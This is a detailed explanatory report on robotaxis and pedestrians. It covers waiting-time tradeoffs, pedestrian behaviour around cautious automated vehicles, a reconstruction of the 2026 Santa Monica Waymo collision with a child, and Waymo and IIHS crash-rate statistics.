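| Pedestrians an hour | Wait until the road is empty | Wait until the car's path is clear |
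|---|---|---|
| 250 | 1.7 s | 0.3 s |
| 1,000 | 11 s | 1.5 s |
| 2,000 | 56 s | 4 s |
| 3,000 | 4 minutes | 9 s |

On a quiet street, a car that always yields loses very little time. At 3,000 pedestrians an hour, a car that waits for an empty road is practically stuck, because the next person usually steps out before the last one has finished crossing. Real waits would be shorter where pedestrians cross in groups or let cars through, and longer where they cross at many points along the same block. Human drivers on such busy streets edge forward until somebody lets them go.

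### Do pedestrians take advantage of cautious cars?

Hulse (2023), in *Pedestrians' perceived vulnerability and observed behaviours relating to crossing and passing interactions*, tested the prediction during a trial of driverless shuttle pods in Greenwich, London. Before the trial, 267 people who lived or worked in the area rated the risk to pedestrians as about the same around AVs as around human-driven vehicles. Researchers then watched 66 people cross in front of or near the pods at an unmarked place in a space shared by pedestrians, cyclists and pods.

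Only 11 per cent of pedestrians waited for the pod to pass, while 48 per cent crossed in front of it and 41 per cent walked round behind it. Of those who crossed in front, about half did so when the pod was within 10 m. In earlier studies of human-driven vehicles at unmarked places, 60 to 65 per cent of pedestrians did not wait, compared with 89 per cent here.

Hulse nevertheless concludes that Millard-Ball's prediction was "not borne out", at least in the short term. Many people who set off boldly then adjusted their path or speed as the pod came closer. When a pod approached people walking along the shared path, 95 per cent moved aside. One man, however, deliberately walked in front of a pod and made it crawl behind him, then shouted at it and let it through.

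The crossing results seem less clear to me than this conclusion suggests.

The share of people who did not wait was higher than in the earlier studies, as Millard-Ball would predict, but those studies took place elsewhere, with faster traffic. The pods travelled at only 15 km/h and could have stopped within about 3 m by braking hard, so stepping out 10 m ahead of one was not very dangerous. Without human-driven pods on the same path for comparison, the observations neither confirm nor refute the prediction.

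Hulse also warns that behaviour may change as people gain experience, and other experiments show signs of this. Pedestrians in the Leeds driver-and-pedestrian simulation became bolder over repeated encounters, and some of the Toronto teenagers made a game of stopping the virtual cars.

In *Modelling vehicle-pedestrian interactions at unsignalised locations employing game-theoretic models*, Kalantari (2023) used the encounters from that Leeds simulation to test whether people behave as game theory predicts. Pedestrians always went first at a zebra crossing if the car was at least 5 seconds away. Without markings, they went first in just over 80 per cent of encounters even when the car was 7 seconds away. In Kalantari's statistical model, a zebra crossing had the same effect on who went first as the car being 2.7 seconds further away.

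Kalantari then compared five models of these choices. One was a standard logistic model, two assumed that both people follow a Nash equilibrium, and two came from behavioural game theory, which allows for people's limited and inconsistent reasoning. The best behavioural model predicted who went first more accurately than the others, and it also predicted which encounters would take longest to resolve. The models differed less in a second test, which used recordings from a real marked crossing in Leeds.

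This is evidence against assuming that pedestrians calculate perfectly, but it does not refute Millard-Ball. Someone can learn that a car always stops without working out an equilibrium. The simulation also used human drivers, and because nobody could get hurt, it left out the largest payoff in the game, which is injury.

Residents interviewed by Nordhoff and colleagues reported that some people exploit real robotaxis, although caution was a more common response. Testing the prediction would require comparing how often pedestrians step out in front of robotaxis and human drivers on the same streets, which the interviews do not show.

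### More assertive robotaxis

Waymo has made its cars less passive. In The Wall Street Journal's *Waymo’s Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies* (2025), Chris Ludwick, a senior director of product management at Waymo, says the company has been trying to make them "confidently assertive". He says that cars that are too passive disrupt traffic, and that the change was necessary to expand the service in a city as busy as San Francisco. A pedestrian told the newspaper that a Waymo car began to accelerate as soon as he had walked past its front.

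William Riggs, a professor at the University of San Francisco, saw a Waymo car creep forward before a pedestrian had finished crossing, according to WDEF's *Driverless Taxis Display Human-Like Behaviors on San Francisco Streets*. Waymo says this assertiveness helps its cars blend in and makes them easier to predict.

A company would want this because, in the waiting-time table, a car that leaves when its own path is clear waits 4 seconds on average instead of 56 at 2,000 pedestrians an hour. But the car relies on its prediction that the person will keep walking away, and some people fall, like the girl in the Noe Valley dispute that Maxwell reported. A car moving at walking pace can stop almost at once, so the danger is small if its sensors keep track of the person and it accelerates slowly.

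Driving more assertively doesn't solve the game of chicken either, because the car still has to stop for anyone who steps in front of it. Creeping forward can shorten the car's wait when someone has nearly finished crossing, and it may persuade a hesitant pedestrian to stay on the kerb, but it won't deter people who know the car has to stop.

It has not ended the complaints about passivity either. In Axios' *What San Francisco readers really think about Waymo* (2026), a reader says the cars freeze or overreact to minor obstacles and cause traffic jams. Maxwell's *As Waymo Works to Solve Problems, It Creates New Ones* (2026) summarises a CNN investigation that found close calls with pedestrians and cyclists. Both complaints can be justified, since a car with poor predictions may stop for someone who is only standing there and drive on when someone is about to cross. Making the car more assertive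 reduces unnecessary stops but risks more failures to yield, whereas better predictions could reduce both.

### The case for slower traffic, and the case against

Millard-Ball suggests that cities could benefit if cars always yield to pedestrians. They could create streets designed for people on foot and move passenger drop-offs to the edge of busy districts. In TransportXtra's *Self-driving cars will pave way for people-friendly streets, says study*, he adds that cyclists could ride in ordinary traffic lanes with more confidence and that parents might let their children play on residential streets. If car trips in city centres became slower, more people might walk or cycle.

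Pedestrians already lose time waiting for cars at places where pedestrians legally have priority. A car that always yields shifts some of that delay to its passengers. Slower traffic would also reduce the need for cars to predict who will cross.

Whether people save time overall depends on how the car yields. A full stop from 50 km/h delays each passenger by about 11 seconds, while a pedestrian who lets a single car pass usually loses only a few. For a car with one passenger, a full stop therefore loses time in total if it lets one pedestrian cross, but probably saves time if it lets a group of five cross. A soft yield at low speed delays the car by less than a second, so it is worthwhile even for one pedestrian.

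The delays would affect people with few alternatives as well as those who could walk. Hulse points out that always yielding would make AVs less useful for taking less mobile people to and from stations. Buses would also get stuck behind the stopped cars. In a release about Millard-Ball's article, UC Santa Cruz says that the cars' strategic disadvantage in urban traffic may hold back their adoption. If passengers choose human drivers to get through traffic faster, a city could lose any safety benefit the AVs would have brought.

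City governments might also respond by restricting pedestrians. Millard-Ball mentions fences along the sidewalk, fewer crosswalks and stricter enforcement against jaywalking as ways to keep traffic moving. California and New York City have recently relaxed enforcement, but few of the cars on their streets were driverless at the time.

The most serious objection to always yielding is that it may encourage dangerous crossings on fast roads. Pedestrians can safely step in front of a car only if it has room to stop, and at 50 km/h it needs about 21 m even with hard braking. Someone who has learned downtown that robotaxis always stop may step out 15 m in front of one on an arterial road, or in front of a human driver in the next lane. The argument for letting pedestrians go first is therefore much stronger on a 30 km/h shopping street than on the arterials where most American pedestrians die.

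Chen and colleagues propose judging a car's driving strategy by two limits, a maximum crash rate and a maximum time to get through the crossing. A more aggressive car takes less time but is likely to crash more often, so an acceptable strategy has to stay within both limits. On a fast, crowded road, there may be no such strategy. The city would then have to lower the speed limit, install a signal or accept longer delays.

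## The 2026 Santa Monica collision: a child hidden by a double-parked car

On the morning of 23 January 2026, a Waymo robotaxi with nobody on board hit a nine-year-old girl near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. She got up and walked to the kerb with minor injuries. The car was travelling at 17 mph (27 km/h). In the earlier examples, the car could see the pedestrian at the kerb, so at that speed it could wait for them to step off and still stop by braking hard. In Santa Monica, a tall SUV hid the girl until she was almost in front of the car.

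### What happened on 24th Street

Waymo reported the collision to NHTSA the same day, and the agency opened an investigation five days later. NHTSA's opening notice, *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026), places the collision within two blocks of a school during normal drop-off hours, with other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles nearby. According to the notice, the child ran across the street towards the school from behind a double-parked SUV.

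The NTSB is also investigating, and has video from a school surveillance camera and from the robotaxi. Its preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), describes a queue of five cars waiting at a stop sign rather than double-parked cars. The girl got out of the fifth car by the right rear door, went towards its front, and crossed "at a rapid pace" between it and the Chevrolet Suburban ahead. The robotaxi had just dropped off a passenger in front of the school and turned left, and was passing the queue in the opposite direction, so she came from its left. The robotaxi hit her near its right headlight, so she had crossed most of its width.

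The NTSB's version is probably more accurate, since it is based on video. In that version, the scene is also harder for a passing car to predict, because a child could get out of any vehicle in a school queue and appear in any gap.

Waymo says in *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) that its car detected the girl as soon as she began to emerge and slowed from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before it hit her. The car stopped almost immediately after. A Waymo remote assistance agent in Michigan called 911 and later directed the car to the kerb, where it stayed until police arrived. According to Santa Monica Daily Press' *Student Involved in Low-Speed Collision with Waymo Autonomous Vehicle*, police said that the girl had crossed outside the crosswalk and away from the crossing guard.

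The speed limit at the point of impact was 25 mph, but a 15 mph school zone had ended only about 40 feet (12 m) earlier. Santa Monica Next's *NTSB Offers Initial Assessment of Waymo Crash Near Grant Elementary* infers that the car was probably speeding moments before the crash. That is possible, but the published facts don't settle it. The car probably began to brake about 4 m before impact, 8 m after leaving the school zone. It could have left the zone at 15 mph and reached 17 mph over those 8 m by accelerating gently, at 0.8 m/s². But if it had held a steady 17 mph for much more than a second before braking, it would have been speeding in the school zone.

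### A crossing without a visible waiting stage

Occlusion is the hiding of a pedestrian from the vehicle's sensors by a parked car or another object. From the vehicle's side, it removes the first of the three stages of a crossing. The girl may have paused between the two cars or run straight through, but either way the robotaxi had no posture to interpret, no glance up the road, and no head movement two seconds before the first step. A model of wait time needs a person to apply it to. (The Toronto model would not have suited her anyway, since its designers left children out.)

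Occlusion also cuts the second stage short. If the girl ran at 3 m/s and the robotaxi passed 1 m from the queue, she covered about 2.7 m in the 0.9 seconds between coming into view and being hit. The speed and the gap are guesses, but the time can't have been much longer if she was running. The prediction models described earlier need between half a second and two seconds of observations before they can forecast anything, and the car has to start braking before then. In Tempe, by contrast, the radar detected Elaine Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, but the software failed to make use of that time.

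Although a car can't predict what a hidden child will do, it can estimate how likely it is that a child is hidden nearby. The robotaxi had many clues: a school, the time of day, a crossing guard, other children, and a line of stopped cars. It had also just dropped someone off at the school. NHTSA is investigating whether the car "exercised appropriate caution" given such signs, which concerns its speed before the girl appeared rather than its braking.

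### How much difference one mile per hour made

Under the braking formula used for the Tempe crash, the square of a car's speed falls by the same amount over each metre, so the car loses most of its speed near the end of the stop. The robotaxi slowed from 17 mph to 6 mph before contact, which reduced its speed squared by 253 (17² − 6²). A car that braked equally hard from the same place would have stopped before reaching the girl if it had been travelling slower than about 15.9 mph, the square root of 253.

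| Speed when braking starts | Speed at the point of contact |
|---|---|
| 25 mph (the limit at the crash site) | 19 mph |
| 20 mph | 12 mph |
| 17 mph (what happened) | 6 mph |
| 16 mph | Under 2 mph |
| 15 mph (the limit 40 feet earlier) | Stops short |

So a car braking from just below 16 mph would have avoided the collision, though from 15 mph it would have stopped only about 40 cm short. Waymo rounded its speeds, so the threshold could be off by about half a mile per hour in either direction. The table also slightly understates the impact speeds of faster cars, because it ignores the extra distance they cover before their brakes respond. A driver going at the posted limit of 25 mph would have hit the girl at 19 mph or more.

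The energy of an impact is also proportional to the square of the speed. A car is so much heavier than a child that it hardly slows down when it hits one, and the child's body picks up much of the car's speed within a fraction of a second. At 6 mph the energy is (6 ÷ 14)², or about 18 per cent, of the energy at 14 mph, the speed at which Waymo says an attentive human would have hit her.

The risk of injury depends on the energy of the impact, but also on the height of the bonnet, which part of the body the car strikes, and how the person lands. Brian Tefft's widely used 2011 study for the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety put the average risk of severe injury at 10 per cent at 16 mph, 25 per cent at 23 mph and 50 per cent at 31 mph. Those averages are for pedestrians of all ages, and a small child may fare differently, but they suggest that a child hit at 14 mph would probably have escaped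 severe injury too. The girl's minor injuries are therefore consistent with Waymo's claim that its car reduced the harm, but they are weak evidence for it.

### Waymo's model of an attentive driver

Waymo attributes the 14 mph figure to its "peer-reviewed model," which it does not name. The model is presumably NIEON, which stands for a non-impaired driver with eyes on the conflict. In *Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System*, Scanlon, Kusano and two colleagues (2026), who all worked at Waymo, describe this driver as always attentive and completely consistent, and say that no such driver exists in the human population.

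The driver modelled by NIEON reacts faster when a conflict develops faster. *Measuring Surprise in the Wild* (2023) points out that real traffic often has no clear moment at which to start timing a reaction, so the model starts at the first surprising evidence of a conflict. For a child hidden by an SUV, that would be about when part of her comes into view. The ramp-up time runs from then until the evidence is strong enough that a driver has to act. The model's response time is a linear function of this ramp-up time, fitted to recordings of human drivers who were looking at the road.

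The modelled driver then brakes. The deceleration increases at 30 m/s³ until it reaches 8.3 m/s², which takes just under 0.3 seconds. Waymo's researchers took both figures from human crashes and near-crashes. They also simulate swerving left and right while braking, and discard any swerve that would leave the road or hit a fixed object such as a raised kerb.

Waymo's statement gives no response time for Santa Monica, but the speeds allow a rough estimate of how much sooner the robotaxi braked than the modelled driver. If its brakes built up force in the same way as the model's, the robotaxi began to brake about 4 m before contact and the modelled driver about 2 m before. A car at 17 mph covers the 2 m difference in a quarter of a second. Braking that much sooner could therefore explain why the robotaxi hit the child at 6 mph rather than the modelled driver's 14 mph.

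A computer could plausibly have that advantage over a person. Under the earlier guesses about the girl's speed and the gap, the modelled driver braked about 0.4 seconds after she came into view, which is extremely quick for a human. If she was moving at only 2 m/s, it braked after 0.9 seconds. Many real drivers would have taken longer, and some would have hit her at the full 17 mph before their brakes had any effect. The model therefore seems to set a demanding standard for reactions. Waymo can also adjust the model by changing one constant in its response-time formula, which *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (2022) says is similar to choosing a different percentile of human drivers.

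Scanlon and colleagues tested the model on reconstructions of fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona. In 16 conflicts that another road user started, Waymo's software avoided 12 collisions and the modelled driver avoided 10. Compared with the original crashes, the software reduced the risk of serious injury by 93 per cent and the modelled driver reduced it by 84 per cent. The sample is small, but as in the Santa Monica estimate, the software did somewhat better than an ideal human once a conflict had begun.

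### The objection that a careful driver would have gone slower

The NIEON model starts too late to address the main criticism of the robotaxi. Scanlon and colleagues distinguish between avoiding a conflict, for example by keeping to the speed limit or "managing occlusions", and avoiding a collision once the conflict exists. NIEON covers only the second and takes everything the automated car did beforehand, including its speed, as given. The attentive human in Waymo's comparison therefore also drives past the school queue at 17 mph, whether or not a careful person would have.

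This is a sensible way to test reactions separately, and Scanlon and colleagues are open about it. Waymo was less clear in its public statement. It said that an attentive human "in this same situation" would have hit the girl at about 14 mph, and few readers would guess that the situation includes the robotaxi's choice of speed. Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, similarly told a Senate committee on 4 February that the car had mitigated harm that would have occurred with a human driver, according to Eno Center for Transportation's *Senate Commerce Holds Long-Awaited AV Hearing*.

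By the same calculation, a human with the model's reactions would have stopped in time from about 12 mph. Passing 30 m of queued cars at 12 mph instead of 17 takes less than two seconds longer.

A careful driver may not have slowed to 12 mph. Some parents and teachers surely would have, on a street where they had seen children run out before, but many other people drive past schools at or above the speed limit. The 14 mph figure is for a driver with excellent reflexes who chooses the same speed as the robotaxi, so it describes neither group.

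In June, Waymo (2026) introduced ReD (Reference Driver), a model developed with the Delft University of Technology that could address this. ReD simulates how a competent driver revises their beliefs as a scene develops and chooses between braking and swerving. Waymo says it can also represent a driver who anticipates a risk and stays out of the conflict. A simulation in which ReD set its own speed past the queue on 24th Street would be far more informative than the 14 mph figure, but the result would still depend on how much caution Waymo's researchers had built into the model.

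### Choosing a speed for someone who may not be there

A car's planning software can deal with occlusion by adding an imaginary pedestrian wherever something blocks the sensors' view. It assumes that a person just behind the obstruction could be about to step out at some plausible speed, then looks for a speed at which the car could avoid hitting them. The idea fits Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a broader approach that Scanlon and colleagues mention. Published in 2017, it is a set of constraints meant to keep a car out of situations where it can't avoid a collision.

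The calculation is short. Let T be the time the imaginary person needs to get from the hiding place to the car's path, which is the width of the gap between them divided by the person's speed. If the car is near enough, it will have gone past before T is up. If it is further away, it has to be able to stop. It can always do one or the other if

car's speed ≤ 2 × deceleration × (T − delay)

The table gives the highest speed that meets this condition, for braking at 8 m/s² after a delay of 0.2 seconds.

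| Gap between the car and the hiding place | Person walks out at 1.4 m/s | Person runs out at 3 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| 1 m | 18 mph | 5 mph |
| 1.5 m | 31 mph | 11 mph |
| 2 m | 44 mph | 17 mph |

A car travelling at 17 mph, 1 m from the queue, could just avoid hitting a child who walked out, but not one who ran. An extra half metre of clearance more than doubles the safe speed for a running child, so a planner should slow the car and also move it away from the queue where the lane allows. The condition covers only collisions with the front of the car, so a child could still run into its side.

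A car cannot apply the strictest figure, 5 mph, everywhere, because it would take seven and a half minutes to pass a kilometre of parked cars, nearly all of which hide nobody. The planner therefore has to weigh the delay against the risk of hitting a hidden pedestrian, given the probability that one is there, just as it weighs delay against risk for a visible pedestrian at the kerb. That probability is tiny on an empty street at three in the morning. It is many times higher beside a school queue at drop-off time, where slowing down adds a couple of seconds, so the car should drive more slowly there.

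The probability that a child will run out is hard to estimate. Children rarely run out from between cars, even at schools, so a fleet will have few examples to learn from, and a company may have to set the level of caution by judgement. A map can provide the school's location and hours, but the car's sensors have to detect other clues, such as a queue, an open door, or children on the far pavement.

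### Braking tests with a hidden child

Regulators and safety organisations already test whether cars brake for a child who comes out from behind parked vehicles. They designed these tests for the automatic emergency braking in ordinary cars. The US test is part of Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard No. 127, which NHTSA issued in 2024. Euro NCAP, the European programme that gives new cars star ratings, runs a similar test.

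| | US standard No. 127 | Euro NCAP |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of the car | 10 to 50 km/h (6 to 31 mph) | Up to 60 km/h (37 mph) |
| Speed of the child dummy | 5 km/h | 5 km/h |
| Result | The car must not touch the dummy | Points towards a rating, with some credit for slowing down |
| Dates | Issued in May 2024 with a deadline of September 2029 for most carmakers | Hidden child in the ratings since 2016 |

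The US requirement is stricter in one way, since a car that only slows down fails. Euro NCAP tests at higher speeds, but no law requires carmakers to do well in its test.

The robotaxi's speed of 17 mph was well within both tests' ranges, but the collision does not mean that it would fail either test. The dummy represents a running child but moves at only 1.4 m/s, the walking speed in the earlier examples. The car would have less than half as much warning of a child running at 3 m/s. Both tests also time the dummy to meet the middle of the car's front, which gives the car longer to brake than if the dummy met the nearest corner. The girl in Santa Monica had got even further across, almost to the far headlight, but she was probably moving much faster than the dummy.

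The tests have the same limitation as NIEON. The car approaches at a set speed, so the tests don't measure whether a system would have slowed down on seeing the parked vehicles. A car could pass at every speed tested and still drive past a school too fast to avoid a child who runs into the road.

### The investigations and what Waymo has changed

Neither federal investigation appears to have produced a public finding. In its preliminary account, dated 3 March 2026, the NTSB said it was investigating all aspects of the crash. It intends to determine a probable cause and issue safety recommendations. NHTSA's inquiry, which covers an estimated 3,067 vehicles with the same generation of software, also appears to be open. The agency is examining how the cars are meant to behave in and around school zones, whether they obey posted speed limits there, and what the robotaxi did after the impact.

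NHTSA asked Waymo how it maps school zones, how its cars recognise children and groups of children, and what relevant design changes it had made in the previous three years. Waymo replied, but its answers are missing from the published copy, apparently because they were confidential.

Waymo has not publicly described any change to how its cars pass queues or parked vehicles near schools. Peña told the Senate hearing that the company had already made software changes, but the longer quotation in SlashGear's *Tesla And Waymo Push Back On Robotaxi Critics* shows that he was answering a question about Waymo cars in Austin that had failed to yield to school buses. ABC7 News' *Tesla, Waymo defend autonomous vehicle safety as Congress weighs federal standards* reports his statement after listing Santa Monica among several incidents, which could give the impression that Waymo made the changes because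 of this collision.

The school bus problem has since grown into a separate case. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that NHTSA opened a recall query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles in November 2026. Unlike a stopped school bus, the queue on 24th Street had no lights and no legal rule requiring cars to wait. The robotaxi had to obey the 25 mph limit and section 22350 of the California Vehicle Code, which forbids driving faster than is reasonable for the conditions but sets no specific speed for passing a school queue.

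## Robotaxi crash records: what they show about pedestrians

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's robotaxis had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody in the driver's seat, mostly in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area and Los Angeles. Waymo counts seven pedestrian crashes with injuries over that distance. It estimates that human drivers would have had 93, so the robotaxis' rate was about 93 per cent lower. The Santa Monica collision happened in this period and is presumably one of the seven.

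The methods come from peer-reviewed papers by Waymo's researchers. Scanlon and others published the human benchmarks in 2024. Kusano and others applied them that year to the first 7.1 million driverless miles, and in 2025 to 56.7 million miles. The 2025 paper also divided the crashes into eleven types. The newest figures cover nearly five times as many miles as that paper.

### How Waymo builds the human benchmark

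Waymo starts with police-reported crashes and vehicle mileage in the counties where it operates, excluding freeways. Dense districts have more crashes per mile than quiet ones, so Waymo gives more weight to the areas where its cars drive most.

It then corrects for crashes not reported to the police. NHTSA estimates that 32 per cent of injury crashes go unreported, so every 68 reported crashes are counted as 100, which raises the human rate by nearly half. Waymo does not correct its own count, because companies must report every crash in which anyone alleges an injury. Without the correction, the benchmark would be about 63 pedestrian crashes instead of 93, and Waymo's rate would still be 89 per cent lower than the human rate.

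The 32 per cent figure is a national estimate for all injury crashes, and Waymo acknowledges that under-reporting may differ between cities. Crash rates are also higher late at night, but Waymo can't adjust for time of day because the human mileage data are annual averages.

### An independent study with a single pedestrian crash

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American car insurers, also compared robotaxi crashes with those of human drivers. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) used the crash reports that companies filed with NHTSA from July 2021 to December 2024. They removed robotaxi crashes that they judged too minor for a reasonable person to have reported to the police, rather than adding unreported crashes to the human count.

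| | Waymo's own data | IIHS study |
|---|---|---|
| Driverless miles | 271.3 million | About 50 million |
| Waymo pedestrian crashes | 7 | 1 |
| Expected from human drivers | 93 | About 4 |
| Waymo's rate compared with humans | 93% lower | 76% lower |
| 95% confidence interval | 84% to 96% lower | 97% lower to 69% higher |

The IIHS result is therefore compatible with a large reduction, no difference or even a higher rate than that of human drivers. The interval is so wide because it depends almost entirely on the number of robotaxi crashes, n. To get its two ends, divide and multiply the ratio of the two rates by

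e^(1.96 ÷ √n)

This factor is 7.1 with one crash and 2.1 with seven, and it would be 1.2 with 100. The interval for Waymo's data in the table comes from this formula; Waymo itself marks the reduction as statistically significant. More data on human drivers would hardly help, since the IIHS already had 18,723 pedestrian crashes involving them.

A single judgement could also have changed the IIHS estimate considerably. Across all companies, and including supervised driving, 39 incidents involved a pedestrian, and the researchers judged 33 of them too minor to report. If they had counted one more driverless Waymo incident, the estimated reduction would have fallen from 76 to about 52 per cent.

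The two sources also give different rates for how often human drivers hit pedestrians. Waymo's benchmark works out to 0.34 pedestrian injury crashes per million miles, while the IIHS figure for police-reported pedestrian crashes is 0.08. The correction for unreported crashes explains only part of this gap. Without the correction, the two benchmarks for injury crashes of all kinds are nearly equal in Phoenix and Los Angeles, but Waymo's is still 3.6 times as high in San Francisco.

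Most of that gap is probably geographical. The IIHS used the whole urbanised area around San Francisco, whereas Waymo gives more weight to the places where its robotaxis drive. Waymo's approach seems fairer for pedestrian crashes, because a car downtown meets far more people on foot than one in a suburb. But the choice of area greatly affects the result. At the IIHS rate, human drivers would have had about 23 pedestrian crashes in 271.3 million miles, and Waymo's seven would be a reduction of about 69 per cent, with an interval from 36 to 85 per cent. The comparison still favours the robotaxis, even though it is biased against them by counting every alleged injury for Waymo but only police-reported crashes for human drivers.

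### Objections to the company's data

Streetsblog USA (2026) considers the average human driver far too low a standard, because the average includes people who are drunk, speeding or looking at a phone. Teoh and colleagues agree that beating the average driver does not make a robotaxi safe, but think it is useful to compare AVs with the way people really drive. Waymo replies that it is measuring its effect on the status quo, and that nobody records how many miles sober, attentive people drive.

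Another objection is that many robotaxis are empty, so there are fewer people inside to injure. Teoh and colleagues found no occupants in 31 of the 64 driverless Waymo cars in their sample. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, estimates that empty cars account for about 42 per cent of the apparent difference in how often AV and human crashes cause injury. This is a good reason to distrust comparisons of total injuries, but it has little bearing on injuries to pedestrians, who are outside the car.

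Empty robotaxis could still harm pedestrians by adding traffic. Waymo says its cars would have to increase total mileage by more than 80 per cent to cause a net increase in crashes. Based on Waymo's own figures, the threshold for pedestrian injuries is much higher, at about 13 robotaxi miles for every human-driven mile replaced. At the less favourable IIHS rate, it is about three miles.

Hawkins (2026), in *Waymo hits 170 million miles while avoiding serious mayhem*, reports that some safety advocates consider Waymo's data incomplete. Waymo answers this kind of criticism by publishing its mileage and a list of the crashes it counts, which outsiders can match to the federal reports. This makes its calculations easy to check, but even the IIHS had to rely on Waymo for the mileage and descriptions of the crashes.

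The count also excludes crashes in which nothing touched the robotaxi. If a pedestrian jumped out of its way and fell, the injury would not be among the seven. Police data on human drivers have a similar gap, so the omission may not favour either robotaxis or human drivers, but nobody knows how often such injuries happen.

Finally, Waymo's figures combine all its software versions. More than 80 per cent of its driverless miles came after 2024, so the average mostly reflects recent driving. But with seven crashes in total, it would be very hard to detect whether the cars got worse for a few months, for example after the company made them more assertive.

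### Do the records separate mid-block crossings?

Waymo and the IIHS both report all pedestrian crashes in one category, without separating mid-block crashes from those at junctions. Researchers should be able to compare the two types separately, because police reports usually record whether a crash happened at a junction, and the number of crashes of each type could be divided by the same total mileage. But the comparison would split seven robotaxi crashes into even smaller groups.

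The totals limit how high Waymo's mid-block crash rate could plausibly be. Even if all seven Waymo crashes happened mid-block, the upper end of the confidence interval would correspond to about 15 crashes. Waymo's mid-block rate would still be significantly lower than the human rate if at least 15 of the 93 expected human crashes, or 16 per cent, were also mid-block. That seems likely given how many pedestrians die away from junctions, although deaths are a poor guide to where minor injuries happen. With the IIHS rate, at least 15 of the 23 expected human crashes, or about two thirds, would have to be mid-block, which is much less certain.

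Waymo's cars probably injure fewer pedestrians mid-block than human drivers do on the same streets, but the size of the reduction is unknown, and it may not apply to fast arterials. Nearly half of the Waymo crashes in the IIHS sample happened on roads with limits of 25 mph or less, compared with 8 per cent of the human crashes (the limit was unknown for almost a quarter of the human crashes). Crash rates can't be calculated without mileage for each speed limit, but these shares suggest that Waymo's record comes largely from slower streets. Analysts also point out that the cars drive only on urban roads that the company has mapped in advance (Quartz, 2026).

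The record can't yet show whether robotaxis kill fewer pedestrians than human drivers do. At the national average of 7,080 pedestrian deaths in roughly 3.2 trillion miles, human drivers would kill about 0.6 pedestrians in 271.3 million miles. The figure may be higher on city streets, but still too small for a useful comparison. Waymo says it does not yet have enough mileage to assess fatal crashes of any kind.

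A robotaxi that keeps to the speed limit, monitors the road constantly and brakes quickly would hit fewer people than the average driver even if its predictions of who will cross were mediocre. A low injury rate therefore does not show that the software predicts well.

### Why raw counts of federal reports mislead

Since 2021, NHTSA's Standing General Order has required companies to report crashes involving automated driving. By autumn 2026, they had filed 3,773 reports about AVs. Jang removed older versions of reports, duplicates, and crashes that happened in parking lots or during manual driving, which left 2,668 incidents. Many of the duplicates were there because two companies, such as Cruise and its owner, General Motors, had to report the same crash.

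The number of reports also depends on mileage and on which crashes companies must report. Waymo's total driverless mileage grew more than fivefold between the end of 2024 and June 2026, so its crash count would have risen steeply even if its cars had become somewhat safer. In June 2025, NHTSA stopped requiring reports of many minor incidents, which pushed the count down.

A crash report may mention a pedestrian whom the robotaxi did not hit. In Denver in August 2026, a human driver rear-ended a Waymo car that was yielding to a pedestrian, as Metzger (2026) reports in *Self-driving Waymo involved in crash in Denver, police say not at fault*. Police cited the driver for following too closely. The IIHS researchers did not count such cases as pedestrian crashes, but a search for the word "pedestrian" would find them.

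A robotaxi's presence in a crash report is weak evidence that it caused the injury. According to Waymo's account in ABC7 San Francisco's *Woman critically injured in 2-car crash involving Waymo vehicle in Southern California* (2026), a car hit a woman pushing a cart across Venice Boulevard in Los Angeles early on 26 July 2026, then swerved into the opposite lane and hit a Waymo robotaxi. Police were still investigating the cause. The Machine Record's *A car that had struck a pedestrian on Venice Boulevard* reports that the federal file lists the crash as one with a serious injury to a pedestrian and the Waymo's automated system engaged.

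An SUV hit a man on Maple Avenue in Dallas on the night of 7 August and threw him into a Waymo car in the opposite lane. He died. Police described this sequence in CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo* (2026), and Ardary's *Dallas pedestrian dies after being struck by SUV, thrown into Waymo* (2026) gives the same order of impacts. Both crashes happened too late to be included in Waymo's June figures.

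Leaving out every crash that a robotaxi became involved in after the first impact would create a new bias, because police data on human drivers include such crashes. The first driver is also not always responsible for all the harm. In October 2023, another vehicle threw a pedestrian into the path of a Cruise robotaxi in San Francisco. The robotaxi dragged the person and probably made the injuries worse, and Cruise stopped driverless operation that month. When calculating crash rates, researchers should count these crashes the same way for robotaxis and human drivers. To judge how well a robotaxi anticipates pedestrians, they have to examine what it could have done in each case.

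Companies also write the crash descriptions themselves, which can affect how others classify a crash. Jang used a language model to read these descriptions. In 26 crashes, the recorded points of contact showed that the AV had struck the other party, but the model's output matched that finding in only seven. Jang therefore relied on the contact data for that part of the analysis.

### Other robotaxi companies

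Waymo is the only operator that publishes enough mileage for a comparison of this kind. The IIHS found two reportable pedestrian crashes among 41 involving driverless Cruise vehicles and one among 64 for Waymo, but without Cruise's mileage this does not show which company hit pedestrians more often. The two companies also reported driverless cars differently. Waymo lists no operator, whereas Cruise listed a remote one, so a search for crashes involving cars with no operator finds almost only Waymo's.

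An earlier study, *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024), included some mileage from both companies. It found that Cruise's driverless service in San Francisco had crashes with pedestrians, cyclists and other vulnerable road users at a rate not dramatically different from human drivers' rate. But Cruise had reported only about 750,000 driverless miles. By Waymo's benchmark, human drivers have one pedestrian injury crash per roughly three million miles, so the study could hardly have detected a difference in pedestrian injuries.

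### Near-collisions at an Italian zebra crossing

Near-collisions are much more common than injuries, so researchers need far less driving data to compare vehicles by them. In *Comparative Conflict Analysis between Autonomous and Human-Operated Vehicles with Pedestrians* (2026), Avignone, Bassani and colleagues from Turin analysed 24 hours of video, recorded over eight days, of an unsignalised zebra crossing near a hospital. They examined 168 encounters between pedestrians and vehicles, 33 with an automated shuttle and 135 with human-driven vehicles.

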